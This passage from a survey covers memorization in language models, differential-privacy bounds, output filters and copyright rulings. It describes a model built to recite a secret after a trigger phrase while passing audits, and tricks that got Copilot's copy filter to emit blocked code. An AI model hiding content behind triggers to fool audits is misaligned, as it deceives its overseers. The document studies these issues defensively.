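The best blind guess is sometimes a poor baseline. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which each picture has a 50 percent chance of being the *Mona Lisa* and is otherwise a photo of a random citizen. An attacker who always guesses the *Mona Lisa* is almost certain to name a picture in the dataset, so the limit on an attack's success rate is close to 100 percent and would permit an attack that recovers a citizen's photo. Large text collections have the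 same problem because they nearly always contain certain software licenses and famous quotations.

Cohen and colleagues instead give an attacker a trained model and check the attacker's answer against both the training data and a fresh dataset from the same source. The *Mona Lisa* would match both datasets, but a particular citizen's photo would almost never match the fresh one. The attacker's chance of matching the training data may be at most e^ε times the chance of matching the fresh data, plus δ. Extraction tests use unseen passages as controls in a similar way.

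Swanberg and colleagues derived a limit that depends on the guess the attacker actually makes. If that guess had a probability p of being right before the attacker saw the model, then under the simple form of the definition its probability afterwards is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

At ε = 2, this limit is again 7.4 in a billion for a random nine-digit number, and 88 percent for a guess that already had an even chance of being right. An easy guess about one record no longer raises the limit for a harder guess about another.

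They also calculated how strict training would have to be to protect different kinds of secrets. They required that the model close at most 5 percent of the gap between the attacker's prior chance of guessing a secret and certainty, even for the most common secret of each kind. Random nine-digit numbers needed an ε of at most 17.8. Names in company emails needed at most 2.37, because the surrounding text leaves few plausible candidates. Nine-digit passwords chosen by people needed at most 0.25, because so many people choose "123456789". An ε that protects random test strings can therefore be far too high to protect real personal data.

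### Loose proofs and weak attacks

The proven limit on leakage is often far above the leakage anyone has measured. The proof may be loose, in which case the true risk is lower than the limit, or the attack used to measure leakage may be weak, in which case the true risk is higher than the measurement. Distinguishing these explanations requires both a better proof and a better attack.

Hayes and colleagues compared a proven bound with measured leakage for image classifiers. Their attacker could see every noisy gradient during training and knew that the target was one of ten images, so a blind guess would succeed 10 percent of the time. At ε = 4, the simple formula gives a bound of 550 percent, which is no limit at all. By working directly with the noise that DP-SGD adds, they proved limits of about 20 to 35 percent, depending on the training settings. Their best attack succeeded about 15 percent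 of the time where the limit was 20 percent, and 32 percent where it was 35 percent, so most of the gap between the simple formula's bound and the measured leakage came from the formula being loose.

All these settings had the same ε and δ, so those two numbers alone don't determine the risk. The settings differed mainly in how much of the data went into each batch. Kaissis and colleagues explain that a pair of values for ε and δ is one point on a curve. Two training runs can share that point and still give different limits on the success of an attacker who starts with a 10 percent chance.

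Tighter limits could let developers add less noise. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, an image classifier was 62 percent accurate at ε = 1, 89 percent at ε = 10, and 94 percent without differential privacy. A developer worried about reconstruction but not membership inference might reasonably choose the larger ε.

Much of the worst-case risk also comes from assuming that the attacker has a short list of candidates. *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) compares two attackers who see the result of one noisy training step on an item made of 1,000 numbers. With ten candidates, the attacker picks the right one up to 39 percent of the time. Without candidates, the attacker produces a reconstruction whose expected correlation with the original is at most 3.2 percent. Someone trying to learn a stranger's phone number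 from a chatbot is usually closer to the attacker without candidates, but someone with a redacted document may have a short list.

Auditors can find a lower bound on leakage by planting random strings in the training data and trying to recover them. If an auditor reliably recovers half of the planted nine-digit numbers, the simple form of the bound implies that ε is at least 20, whatever the developer claims. Che and colleagues point out that this works only if the strings are hard enough to guess. If each planted secret has only ten possible values, recovering 70 percent of them is still consistent with ε = 2, which allows a recovery rate of up to 7.4 times the 10 percent chance of guessing correctly, or 74 percent.

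Swanberg and colleagues planted 100 secrets while fine-tuning GPT-2 with DP-SGD. To find out how much of the gap between the proven bound and the measured leakage came from the proof, they calculated the best possible attack on a simplified system that adds Gaussian noise directly to each secret. For secrets with equally likely values, that attack almost reached the bound, so the proof was nearly tight. For passwords and names, the attack fell further short of the bound.

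The attack on the real model did much worse than the ideal one, particularly at ε = 10. This may be partly because the attack was weak and partly because the final model leaks less than the proven bound allows. The bound limits what someone could learn by observing every training step, but a user sees only the finished model, which may have lost some of what it learned early in training.

The proven bound can be far looser than the measured leakage when secrets are repeated. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rose sharply with repetition in ordinary training, and that clipping without noise only delayed the rise. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, neither greedy decoding nor random sampling extracted anything, even from text repeated 50 times. If each copy counts as a separate record, the factor in the proven bound for 50 copies is e²⁵⁰,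 or about 10¹⁰⁸, which gives no useful limit for any realistic secret. The measured result is encouraging, but it covers only the two attacks tested.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering a secret despite differentially private training, after tampering with the training data. The attack ranked the secret first among the candidates only when there was so little noise that the paper lists ε as infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the model never generated the secret, and the attack placed it only somewhere in the top 100.

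### Audits that measure only probabilities

Some audits measure only the probability a model gives to each token of a planted text, without attempting extraction. Che and colleagues proved that these probabilities can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate leakage.

They first describe a model that hides the right token at each step among several equally likely ones. Suppose the secret is 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the model offers two equally likely tokens at each step. The secret's code length falls from about 750 bits to 50, so the model has revealed about 700 bits. But 2⁵⁰ texts fit the weights equally well, so even an attacker who can read the weights has only about one chance in a quadrillion of picking the right one. Unlike the encrypted document, this secret stays safe from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The protection would fail if the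 right token were even slightly more likely than the decoy at every step, because greedy decoding would then recover the whole text.

They also describe a model that recites the secret after a trigger phrase but otherwise gives the secret the same probabilities as a model that never saw it. When they built one from a model with on the order of billions of parameters, a single prompt recovered the secret, while standard audits found nothing. Ordinary training is not known to produce either kind of model. The trigger example matters mainly when the person who trains or serves the model wants it to pass an audit.

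### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 examples in each batch.

Many developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data. The Google team points out that this protects the new data but not the original training data, which the model may already have memorized. VaultGemma's guarantee covers all 13 trillion tokens of its training data.

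The guarantee applies separately to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. If a document sampled seven times contained a random nine-digit number once, the upper limit on the probability of guessing that number in one try would be about 1 in 830 instead of 7 in a billion. A novel of 90,000 tokens fills about 88 sequences, so the factor for the whole book is e¹⁷⁶.

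The team ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They found no exact copies and none within a 10 percent edit distance, while they detected memorization in every earlier Gemma model they compared. If the passages were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in a million passages are extractable. The training data contain about 260 billion passages of 50 tokens, so up to 780,000 could still be extractable.

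A random sample is also a poor way to find the passages most at risk. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test probably missed the sequences that the model was most likely to memorize. Finding that the model memorized some of them would not contradict the guarantee if their text occurred in many training sequences. At ε = 2, a license agreement that appears in thousands of sequences has no meaningful protection.

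VaultGemma's privacy came with a large loss of quality. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows are from Google's report, and the last two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored the factual accuracy of text the models wrote.

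| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's team describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy probably does not explain the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe.

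### When the record is the wrong unit

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) explains that differential privacy measures the privacy loss from using each record, but doesn't account for the same information appearing in other records. A person who wants a phone number kept private, whichever record it comes from, may therefore not be protected even by a tight bound if the number appears in several records.

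Suppose an employee's phone number appears in the signature of 300 emails, and a company trains a model on them with each email as one record. At ε = 2, the guarantee holds for each email, but the factor for all 300 emails is e⁶⁰⁰, which is too large to give the phone number any useful guarantee.

Swanberg and colleagues cite an example of such leakage from *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), in which Lukas and colleagues extracted personal data from models trained with differential privacy. Swanberg and colleagues attribute leaks of this kind mainly to data that an attacker can infer from the surrounding text, that resemble data in other records, or that are easy to guess. None of these causes contradicts the proof, because inference and easy guesses raise the attacker's chance of success even without the record in the training data, and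 repetition raises the number of records that the proof has to cover.

A developer can choose a larger unit, such as everything one person wrote. DP-SGD would then clip the combined influence of all that person's text. This usually requires more noise, and it requires knowing who wrote what, which is often impossible for web pages. It also doesn't cover information about that person in text other people wrote. If 20 colleagues each have the employee's number in their own emails, 20 units still contain it even when each author is protected separately.

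Removing duplicates helps more directly, because it lowers k. But deduplication has to find every record that contains the secret, including paraphrases and near-duplicates like those that let Liu and colleagues' retrained models complete deleted texts. Swanberg and colleagues count information from related records as part of what the attacker already knows, as do Che and colleagues. This keeps the mathematics correct but doesn't protect the person whose number is in those records.

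### Whether accurate models have to memorize

The limit on recovering secrets also applies to useful facts. Suppose that only one training record states where a little-known chemist was born, and someone without the record would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of guessing the town. At ε = 2, a model answers questions about such facts correctly at most 0.74 percent of the time on average. The definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish secrets from useful facts, so a developer can't use it to protect every secret that appears in only one record and still have the model learn facts that appear in only one record.

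Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that rare examples make some memorization necessary for the best accuracy. In many datasets, a large share of the examples belong to categories that appear only once or twice. A collection of bird photos might contain just one picture each of many rare species. If rare species together make up a large share of future photos too, a classifier that ignores its one example of each will make many avoidable mistakes.

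*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown et al., 2021) constructs prediction problems in which any sufficiently accurate model has to encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. One example of a category isn't enough to determine which details are typical of the category and which are accidental, so the model has to keep them all.

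These results explain why private training tends to reduce accuracy, but they don't show that a useful language model has to reproduce documents. Feldman's definition concerns whether a model labels an example correctly because it trained on that example. A classifier can memorize the label for a photo of a rare bird without being able to reproduce the photo. Brown and colleagues measure information in bits, and a model can hold many bits about a text that no attacker can recover, as the example with two equally likely tokens shows. Their theorems also concern specially designed problems, so they don't determine how much a model of ordinary English has to store.

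VaultGemma's scores partly fit the argument. It scored 72 percent lower than Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, which depends heavily on specific facts, and 36 percent lower on HellaSwag. But the two models differ in other ways, and the comparison can't show how many of the missing answers came from facts that were rare in the training data. Differential privacy lets a model learn facts that appear in many records, so better private training could recover some of the loss without weakening the guarantee.

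## Output filters and sampling rules that come with proofs

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from each record, but it greatly reduces the model's quality. Developers can instead train a model in the ordinary way and restrict what it outputs. Memorized text stays in the weights, so the restriction protects it only while the developer controls the software that generates the answers. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama can run it without the restriction.

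### A filter that never misses a listed sequence

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter that uses a list of ten-token sequences from the training data. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token and the nine before it form a listed sequence. If they do, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. No listed sequence can therefore appear in the output, whatever the prompt.

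The software stores the list in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally flags a sequence that isn't on the list but never misses one that is. Listing every ten-token sequence in the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes, would take 40.5 gigabytes. The researchers listed only sequences that occur at least ten times, which took 1.6 gigabytes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sentence that appears in a single document.

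Even a filter with a complete list can let through a copy that differs from the original in one token out of every ten. In a 50-token passage, that is five changes, the most that Cooper and colleagues allow in a near-verbatim copy. Models make such changes without any effort by the user. When the filter blocks the expected token, the model may output "&" instead of "and", a misspelling or different whitespace, and then continue with the original text.

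Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on models with up to 6 billion parameters, using training passages that included many heavily repeated ones. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences that two texts share. Without the filter, larger models produced text much closer to the original. With the filter, the average score stayed near 0.6 at every model size, below the 0.75 threshold the researchers used for approximate memorization. Some outputs were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers.

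Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Researchers tested it by giving Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, and Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote out the function with French names. When they put a comment sign in front of each line, it reproduced the original code word for word, with a comment sign on every line.

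A filter could block shorter sequences, but it would block common phrases more often. It can't list every near-verbatim copy, because there are far too many.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed limiting probabilities instead of blocking sequences. They compare the protected model with a "safe" model that never trained on the text in question. The protected model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every output y,

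P_protected(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(y | x)

Equivalently, the code for any output is at most k bits shorter under the protected model than under the safe model. Summing the inequality over a set of outputs gives the same limit for their total probability, so the guarantee also covers near-verbatim copies, which Cooper and colleagues found can be much more likely than the exact text.

Suppose the safe model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻²⁷, or a code length of about 90 bits. The table shows the resulting limits for one answer, and the limits for a random nine-digit number that the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing.

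| Allowance k | Limit for the passage | Limit for the nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in a billion |
| 10 bits | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in a million |
| 25 bits | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.4% |
| 66 bits | 1 in 14 million | none |
| 100 bits | none | none |

With an allowance of 25 bits, an attacker who tries 100,000 prompts has at most a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting the whole passage in one answer. With 100 bits, the formula gives a limit above 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

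The same 25 bits give the phone-number-sized secret little protection. Vyas and colleagues designed the definition for copyright and point out that leaking a few bits can seriously violate someone's privacy but is unlikely to infringe a copyright.

The limit also depends on the prompt. If a user pastes in the passage and asks for a copy, the safe model will repeat it, so the definition allows the protected model to repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

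### Combining two models

To build a protected model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. For any work, at least one of the two models never saw it and can serve as the safe model. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, divided by a number Z that makes the total equal 1:

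P_protected(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Suppose the first model recites a memorized passage half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text. The second model gives the passage a probability of 10⁻²⁷ and writes the same ordinary text at least as often as the first. Z, the sum of the smaller probabilities, is about 0.5, and dividing by Z gives the passage a final probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. The allowance is log₂(1/Z), or about one bit.

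Unlike differentially private training, this method adds no noise. But each model trains on only half the data, and all copies of a work must be in the same half. If a work appears in up to m documents, the developer can instead split the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one model never sees the work.

Calculating Z for whole answers would mean adding up probabilities over every possible text. A more practical version samples an answer from a model trained on all the data. It accepts the answer if its probability under that model is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of the two separately trained models, and otherwise samples again. If it accepts a fraction ν of the answers, the total allowance is k + log₂(1/ν) bits.

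Vyas and colleagues tested this version on a generator of small images. They added many copies of two images to the training data, so that the copies made up about 2 percent of it, and set k to 500 bits. The rule rejected 3.5 percent of the generator's outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. An allowance of 500 bits is small for images of this kind, which typically take about 7,680 bits to encode. If the two copied images also take about that many, the chance of an exact copy is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

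For language models, they applied the minimum rule to one token at a time. With models of 350 million parameters, the average allowance was 7 percent of the average code length of a token. At that rate, a 90-bit passage would have an allowance of about 6 bits, but the average is a poor guide to memorized passages because the two models disagree most on them.

Suppose the first model gives the next token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.1. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.1 for that token, and these minimums add up to at most 0.01 across all other tokens. After division by Z, the combined model produces the memorized token at least 91 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds, but the allowance is nearly as large as the token's code length under the second model.

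### Prompts that make the limit empty

The same thing can happen with a whole passage. If the first model always answers a certain prompt with the passage, every other answer has a minimum of zero. The passage's minimum may be only 10⁻²⁷, but dividing by Z raises it to 1.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* uses this to prove that the minimum rule can fail completely. It describes a training method that builds a lookup table from the ideas in each work to its full text. A prompt that describes a work's ideas, without any of its wording, then makes the combined model return the whole work. For example, a description of a rhyming book of advice about life could return *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

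This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because the allowance for such a prompt is as large as the code length of the text. Their construction guarantees an allowance for each prompt but doesn't keep it below a fixed ceiling. A developer could enforce a ceiling by refusing to answer when Z is too small, but this would also block some legitimate answers.

The lookup table is artificial, but an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi suggests that trained models can fail in a similar way. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, they repeatedly prompted a protected image generator and kept the output closest to a target image. When the prompt was the target's original caption, a single attempt copied the image 0.40 percent of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64 percent. Prompts optimized for the attack raised these rates to 8.52 and 77.36 percent. But their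 version of the protection accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of enforcing a fixed limit k, so the results don't show that a fixed limit fails.

### A new allowance for every prompt

A fixed limit applies to each answer separately, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that even a very small limit can let a user reconstruct the entire training set. Suppose the safe model outputs 25 random bits, while the protected model answers prompt 1 with the first 25 bits of the training data, prompt 2 with the next 25, and so on. Each answer is 2²⁵ times as likely as under the safe model, so the protected model meets the definition with k = 25. A user can recover a 90-bit text with four prompts.

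Reducing k to a fraction of a bit only slows the attack. With k = 0.1, the model can output the correct bit 53.6 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. A user who repeats the prompt about 1,000 times and takes the most common answer has a 99 percent chance of getting that bit right.

Ordinary models don't encode their training data this way, but attackers do collect text in pieces. The attack that recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B generated 50 tokens at a time. If a 50-token passage takes 90 bits under the safe model, a 10-token piece takes about 18. A 25-bit allowance makes it practically impossible to get the whole passage in one answer, but doesn't rule out getting each piece with a separate prompt.

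Google Books users could have assembled a book from snippets in the same way. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that a court rejected this argument against Google only because the company had taken steps to prevent users from assembling books. A chatbot could similarly count all of a user's prompts against one allowance, but an attacker could get around this by opening several accounts.

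Differential privacy avoids this problem because later prompts do not use up any more of its ε. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* therefore proposes a definition based on the whole interaction between a user and a model. If a user would copy a protected work with probability at most β had the model never trained on it, the definition requires that the user's probability of copying it with the real model stay below a chosen level.

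The paper proves that differentially private training meets this requirement if no work's protected expression appears in more than one training item. Ignoring the small number δ, the user's chance of copying anything is at most about e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of protected works in the data. At ε = 5 and N = 200,000, this is about 30 million times β. A user with a β of one in a billion therefore has at most a 3 percent chance of copying, but at a β of one in a million the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The paper conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β in roughly this range. It also considers building a suitable dataset feasible for tens of thousands of items, but hopeless at the scale needed to train a large model from scratch.

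### Copies in other documents

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that near access-freeness and differential privacy are both too lenient and too strict as tests of copyright infringement.

The tests are too lenient because a model can learn a work's protected expression from other documents, including quotations and adaptations. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which were based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could copy elements of the photograph without being trained on the photograph itself. Under near access-freeness, if each half of the data contains a version of a text, both models may have memorized it, and the minimum rule won't suppress it.

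Vyas and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested grouping similar works, or all works by one author, before splitting the data. They expect the grouping to be imperfect but good enough for most works. The retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that grouping would be difficult, since near-duplicates remained after the researchers deleted every exact copy.

The tests are too strict because copyright law lets anyone reuse facts and ideas, and sometimes protected wording, as in a parody. The minimum rule, for example, suppresses whatever only one of the two models has learned, including a fact that appears in only one half of the data.

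*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* agrees that mathematics can't replace copyright law but argues that a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can still be useful, even if it is stricter than the law. The paper also accepts Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal objection that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Near access-freeness can therefore help a developer only by making copies less likely, not by excusing those that do appear.

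### A limit on the average

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require splitting the training data. It pairs an ordinary model with a smaller safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the software mixes the two models' predictions, staying as close to the ordinary model as it can within a set allowance for departing from the safe model. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The starting allowance is smaller if the ordinary model predicts parts of the prompt much better than the safe model does, which suggests that the ordinary model has memorized them.

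He and colleagues proved that the total divergence from the safe model stays within a chosen budget for every prompt. In the main version, the budget limits the average number of bits saved across all possible answers. As with Smith's Program A, a small average doesn't rule out a large leak. For the passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷, a 25-bit limit on the average would allow the model to output it about 29 percent of the time. The actual software may do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For a second version, the paper also proves a limit on each individual output, which lowers the allowed probability of that passage from 29 percent to 3 × 10⁻²⁰. In tests, this version wrote more fluently for a given reduction in copying, but less accurately.

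The experiments used budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token, for answers of up to 200 tokens. Ordinary text takes 1.8 to 3.4 bits per token, as noted earlier, so a 200-token passage takes 360 to 680 bits. A budget of 4 per token allows at least 800 bits over 200 tokens, so at 4 or above, neither version's guarantee would exclude a typical passage.

The theorem doesn't predict how much copying will fall. The researchers measured the reduction on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, calculating how much of the difference in copying between the ordinary and safe models each method removed. They considered removing 75 percent to be high protection, which still leaves up to a quarter of the excess copying.

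With Llama 3.1 70B as the ordinary model, *Anchored Decoding* reached this level while getting 53 percent of its factual claims right in a test on biographies. MemFree got 37 percent right at the same level, and the safe model alone got 9 percent right. MemFree reached the 75 percent level with only one of the six pairs of models tested, and instructing the ordinary model not to copy never reached it. *Anchored Decoding* made Llama about 1.1 times slower.

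### An extra layer without a proven limit

In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) add a layer just before the part of the model that predicts the next token, and train only that layer. During training, random noise and a penalty limit how much information passes through it. They aim to keep the model's general knowledge of language while removing the details it needs to recite a passage.

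The paper measures leakage but doesn't prove any limit on it. The researchers counted how many overlapping 100-token stretches of a book the model can complete with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, given the opening of each stretch. They also trained an ordinary extra layer on the same data to see how much of the effect came from the bottleneck. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

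| Book | Original model | With an ordinary extra layer | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The bottleneck reduced extraction in every case, but the ordinary layer also produced much of that reduction. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, the bottleneck added little. With 80-token prompts, the count fell from 320 to 187 with the ordinary layer and to 163 with the bottleneck.

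A passage can also drop out of these counts while remaining easy to extract. If its probability falls just below 1 in 1,000, an attacker can still expect to get it within a few thousand attempts. However, El Zein and colleagues report that the average probability across all stretches, including those below the cutoff, also fell, from about 1 percent to 0.05 percent for *Animal Farm*.

The bottleneck lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.0 to 59.8, while Qwen3 8B, the other model tested, lost almost nothing. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that their results show reduced extraction, not removal of memorized text from the weights. Anyone who has the model's files can restore the original model by removing the extra layer.

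## How courts and regulators decide whether a model contains a text

An output filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but the lyrics stay in the model's weights. If the weights count as a copy of the lyrics, the developer may have infringed copyright just by making the model, even if no user sees a line of the song. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, about whether a model contained copies of works it was trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, instead considers how likely it is that anyone could get personal data out of a model.

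### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. It sued two companies in the OpenAI group over song lyrics by nine German authors, and on November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely in its favor.

The main evidence was the models' output. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT gave large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex to match by coincidence, and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the tokens of the memorized text had very high probabilities, often close to 100 percent. The lyrics were therefore easy to extract, and the court didn't have to decide whether a model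 contains text that is hard to extract.

EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court held that fixing a text in a model is a reproduction and that showing it to a user is another, as Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains. The court considered it irrelevant that the weights hold the lyrics only as probability values.

OpenAI relied on an exception that lets developers copy works for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court applied the exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that lyrics that remain in the finished model no longer serve any analysis. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them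 on infrastructure in Germany. Because the order covers storage, an output filter alone would not satisfy it.

Critics dispute both the court's evidence and its rule. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court relied on selected screenshots and on prompts that merely looked simple. Selected outputs can't show how often a model recites a lyric, but a single long match is good evidence of memorization if the prompt didn't supply the words. Kangxin's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticizes the ruling for treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the weights as infringement. Such a rule would need to limit how much effort the reconstruction may take, since almost any text can be reconstructed with enough attempts.

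OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. In July 2026 GEMA won another case in the regional court, over six songs and the music generator Suno. That ruling isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on a German music site. Conventus Law reports that GEMA's evidence came from repeating identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. An output needs a probability of about 1.7 percent per attempt to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts, so these tests, too, could reliably find only works that are fairly easy to extract.

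The Munich court did not refer the OpenAI case to the EU's Court of Justice, which Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* calls surprising. The Court of Justice does have a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which does not bind the court, advises it not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar does consider that training involves reproduction, but he cautions that some of his comments on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

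### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The main remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

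Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On this view, a model can be an infringing copy even if the finished weights contain no photographs, so the claim didn't depend on extracting Getty's photographs from the model.

Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. Training on the photographs alters the weights, but the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", she wrote, as quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. She held that a model can't be an infringing copy if it doesn't contain a copy. The weights don't directly store pixel values, and a single image has only a limited effect on them, according to an earlier part of the judgment quoted in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026).

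Both statements describe the typical training image and don't rule out exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't store letters directly either, yet it can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Lemley and Cooper point out that researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. They also quote Emad Mostaque, Stability's former chief executive, who said the company had squeezed two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That averages one or two bytes per image, which is far too little to store most of them, but the file is easily large enough to store a few.

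The trial did produce evidence that the model had learned one specific detail, Getty's watermark. Stable Diffusion had generated images with the watermark, and the judge found that this infringed Getty's trademarks in limited circumstances, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The watermark presumably appeared on many photographs in the training data, and repetition makes memorization more likely.

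On December 16, 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Shepherd and Wedderburn, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the Court of Appeal hearing. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK without containing any of the works, and whether it had memorized them would no longer decide such claims.

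The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Both courts asked whether the finished model contained the works. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty's case rested on how Stability had made the model.

### The data protection test

The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after Ireland's regulator asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. For a model to qualify, the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data must be insignificant, whether someone extracts it directly from the model or by querying it. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

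Of the legal tests, the board's comes closest to a guarantee that n queries will succeed with probability at most β. It takes the attacker's resources into account and limits the chance of success, although the board gives no number for either. It also covers attacks by people who have the weights, so an output filter doesn't make an open model anonymous.

The board expects developers to document their tests against known attacks and their safeguards, such as differential privacy. If the documents don't show that the model is anonymous, a regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, which is hard to do by testing alone.

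### Two theories of copies in weights

According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. In a 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took the view that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this view.

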